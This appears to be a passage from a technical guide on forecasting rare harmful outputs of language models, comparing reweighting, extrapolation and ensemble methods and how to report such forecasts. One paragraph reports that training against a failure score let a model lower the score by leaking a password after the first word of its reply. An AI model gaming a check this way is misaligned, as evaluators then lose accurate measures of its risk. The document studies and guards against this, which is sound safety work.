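Suppose harmful responses to a query take two forms, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The unsafe version of the model produces the first form 10% of the time and the second once in a million responses. An evaluator who draws 1,000 responses from this version will see about 100 of the first form and, with a probability of 99.9%, none of the second. In that case, the estimate will be about half the true value, with a standard error of about 10%. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, one response of the second form gets a weight of 100, and the estimate is about 500 times too high. The estimate is correct on average only because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

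*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) found both kinds of error in real models. The researchers took models trained to write secure code, made insecure code more common by more than reversing the effect of that training, and reweighted 1,024 responses to estimate the original failure rate. For short expressions, where the failures took a single form, the typical estimate was within a factor of 1.4 of a direct count. Longer programs could fail in several ways. For one task, the altered model's sample contained none of the failures found in the direct count, and the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of that count, with a 95% interval of 0.8% to 2%. For another, a single rare failure in the sample made the estimate 11 times too high.

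They also used the same sample to measure how quickly the failure rate fell as they reduced the alteration, then extended that trend to the original model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. For the task where reweighting found 1.3%, extrapolation was only 31% too high, but another extrapolated estimate was too low by a factor of eight. If the log failure rate of each form falls along its own straight line, the log of the total curves above the line that describes the forms common in the altered model. Extrapolation is therefore open to the same error as a pooled tail fit. A large gap between the reweighted and extrapolated estimates is a useful warning, since both come from the same responses, but agreement doesn't rule out a form missing from those responses.

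Liu and colleagues deliberately created a similar gap by widening the definition of failure after sampling. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original failures then gave estimates about 60% too low. The weighted-ensemble estimates were off by only 1% to 14% because their samples still came from the original model.

All these methods can miss a mechanism, but they miss different ones:

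| Method | What guides the sampling | Mechanism it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input search with reweighting | How close an input comes to producing the target | Inputs that the search never finds |
| Importance sampling | An unsafe version of the model | Failures that the unsafe version seldom writes |
| Weighted ensemble | Groups of unfinished responses | Failures that look ordinary until late in the response |
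| Conditional levels | The highest scores so far | Prompts unlike any in the first sample, or with ordinary scores until they fail |

When the conditional-levels method starts with 1,000 prompts, a mechanism behind one prompt in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from them. If it is absent, small changes to those prompts may never lead to it, however many levels follow. But the method keeps the prompts from each level, so readers can label them and see how the mix changes. In the tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts but about 30% of those at the fourth level.

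Mixing some ordinary sampling into any of these methods provides a partial check. It meets importance sampling's condition that sampling must be able to produce every harmful response, but a form of harmful response that only the ordinary samples can reach still appears no more often than in plain sampling. An evaluator who knows of several forms can do better by running a separate guide for each.

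### Training a model so that its tail is easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecaster. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, make a Gumbel-tail forecast from the evaluation set, and measure its error on the deployment set. They then train the model to reduce that error. For example, if a rare kind of input scores far above the fitted line, training can lower its scores towards the line.

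In the password game, forecast training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk reduced it by a factor of less than six. In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, and a few layouts contained many traps. Forecast training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 there, about the same as ordinary training for better performance.

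A forecast can also become more accurate because the model gets worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without safeguards in the password game, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any part of the training signal that would raise a risk score. A version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 on toxic prompts from real users and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

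Training against a failure score can also make the score unreliable. In the password game, for example, a model could lower its score by leaking the password after the first word of the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from one of their larger models. Before training, 388 replies leaked the password, and 170 of those did so only after the first word. After training, none did. But in their first attempts on the real users' prompts, training destroyed the model's ability to reply normally, because the term meant to preserve its behaviour acted on the wrong part of the output.

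The training sets must contain the rare kind of input, and the tests used only kinds that appeared in training. The method can therefore improve a forecast for known mechanisms but provides no evidence about unknown ones. An evaluator who receives a model trained this way should test it with failure scores that were not used in training.

### What a forecast report should state

Readers cannot judge a forecast from a single probability. The table shows what an evaluator could report for the running example, along with the failure score and the scale chosen in advance.

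| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms covered | Two, defined by kind of input; readers labelled all 10,000 inputs without seeing scores |
| Weights | 99% and 1%; the smaller has a relative standard error of 10% |
| Exceedances (k) and xi | 9,900 with a xi of 0.25 ± 0.0025; 100 with a xi of 0.50 ± 0.05 |
| Forecast | 1.0 per million above a score of 100; 95% range 0.12 to 4.6 |
| Stability | Using only the top half of the heavier mechanism's scores: 1.0 per million, range 0.05 to 6.4 |
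| Unseen mechanisms | Up to 0.03% of inputs, by the 3/m rule |
| Largest defensible extrapolation | One in 13 million for the two listed mechanisms; one in 3,300 if unseen ones count |

The stability entry should also include the forecasts from a second scale and those made with each mechanism left out in turn. Leaving out the heavier mechanism here would lower the forecast a hundredfold, so readers would know that the forecast depends on 100 inputs.

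The limit for the listed mechanisms depends on how much error the reader of the report can accept. As before, extrapolation multiplies the relative error in xi, here 1/√k, by log R, where R is how many times rarer the target is than the mechanism's threshold. An evaluator who wants the 95% range to stay within about a factor of ten either way therefore needs

log R ≤ (log 10)·√k/1.96.

This allows an R of about 40 with 10 exceedances, 600 with 30, and 130,000 with 100. The heavier mechanism's 100 scores start at a level that one input in 100 reaches, so an R of 130,000 gives the limit of one in 13 million. The formula accounts only for sampling noise. If the tail changes shape beyond that mechanism's highest score, the real limit is lower, so the report should give a reason to expect the shape to continue.

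The second limit is much stricter. A mechanism that accounts for 0.03% of inputs and always scores above 100 could be missing from all 10,000 evaluation inputs, yet it would raise the true chance of failure from one per million to 300 per million. The forecast of one per million therefore holds only for the two listed mechanisms, and the evaluator should state that condition in the same sentence as the number.
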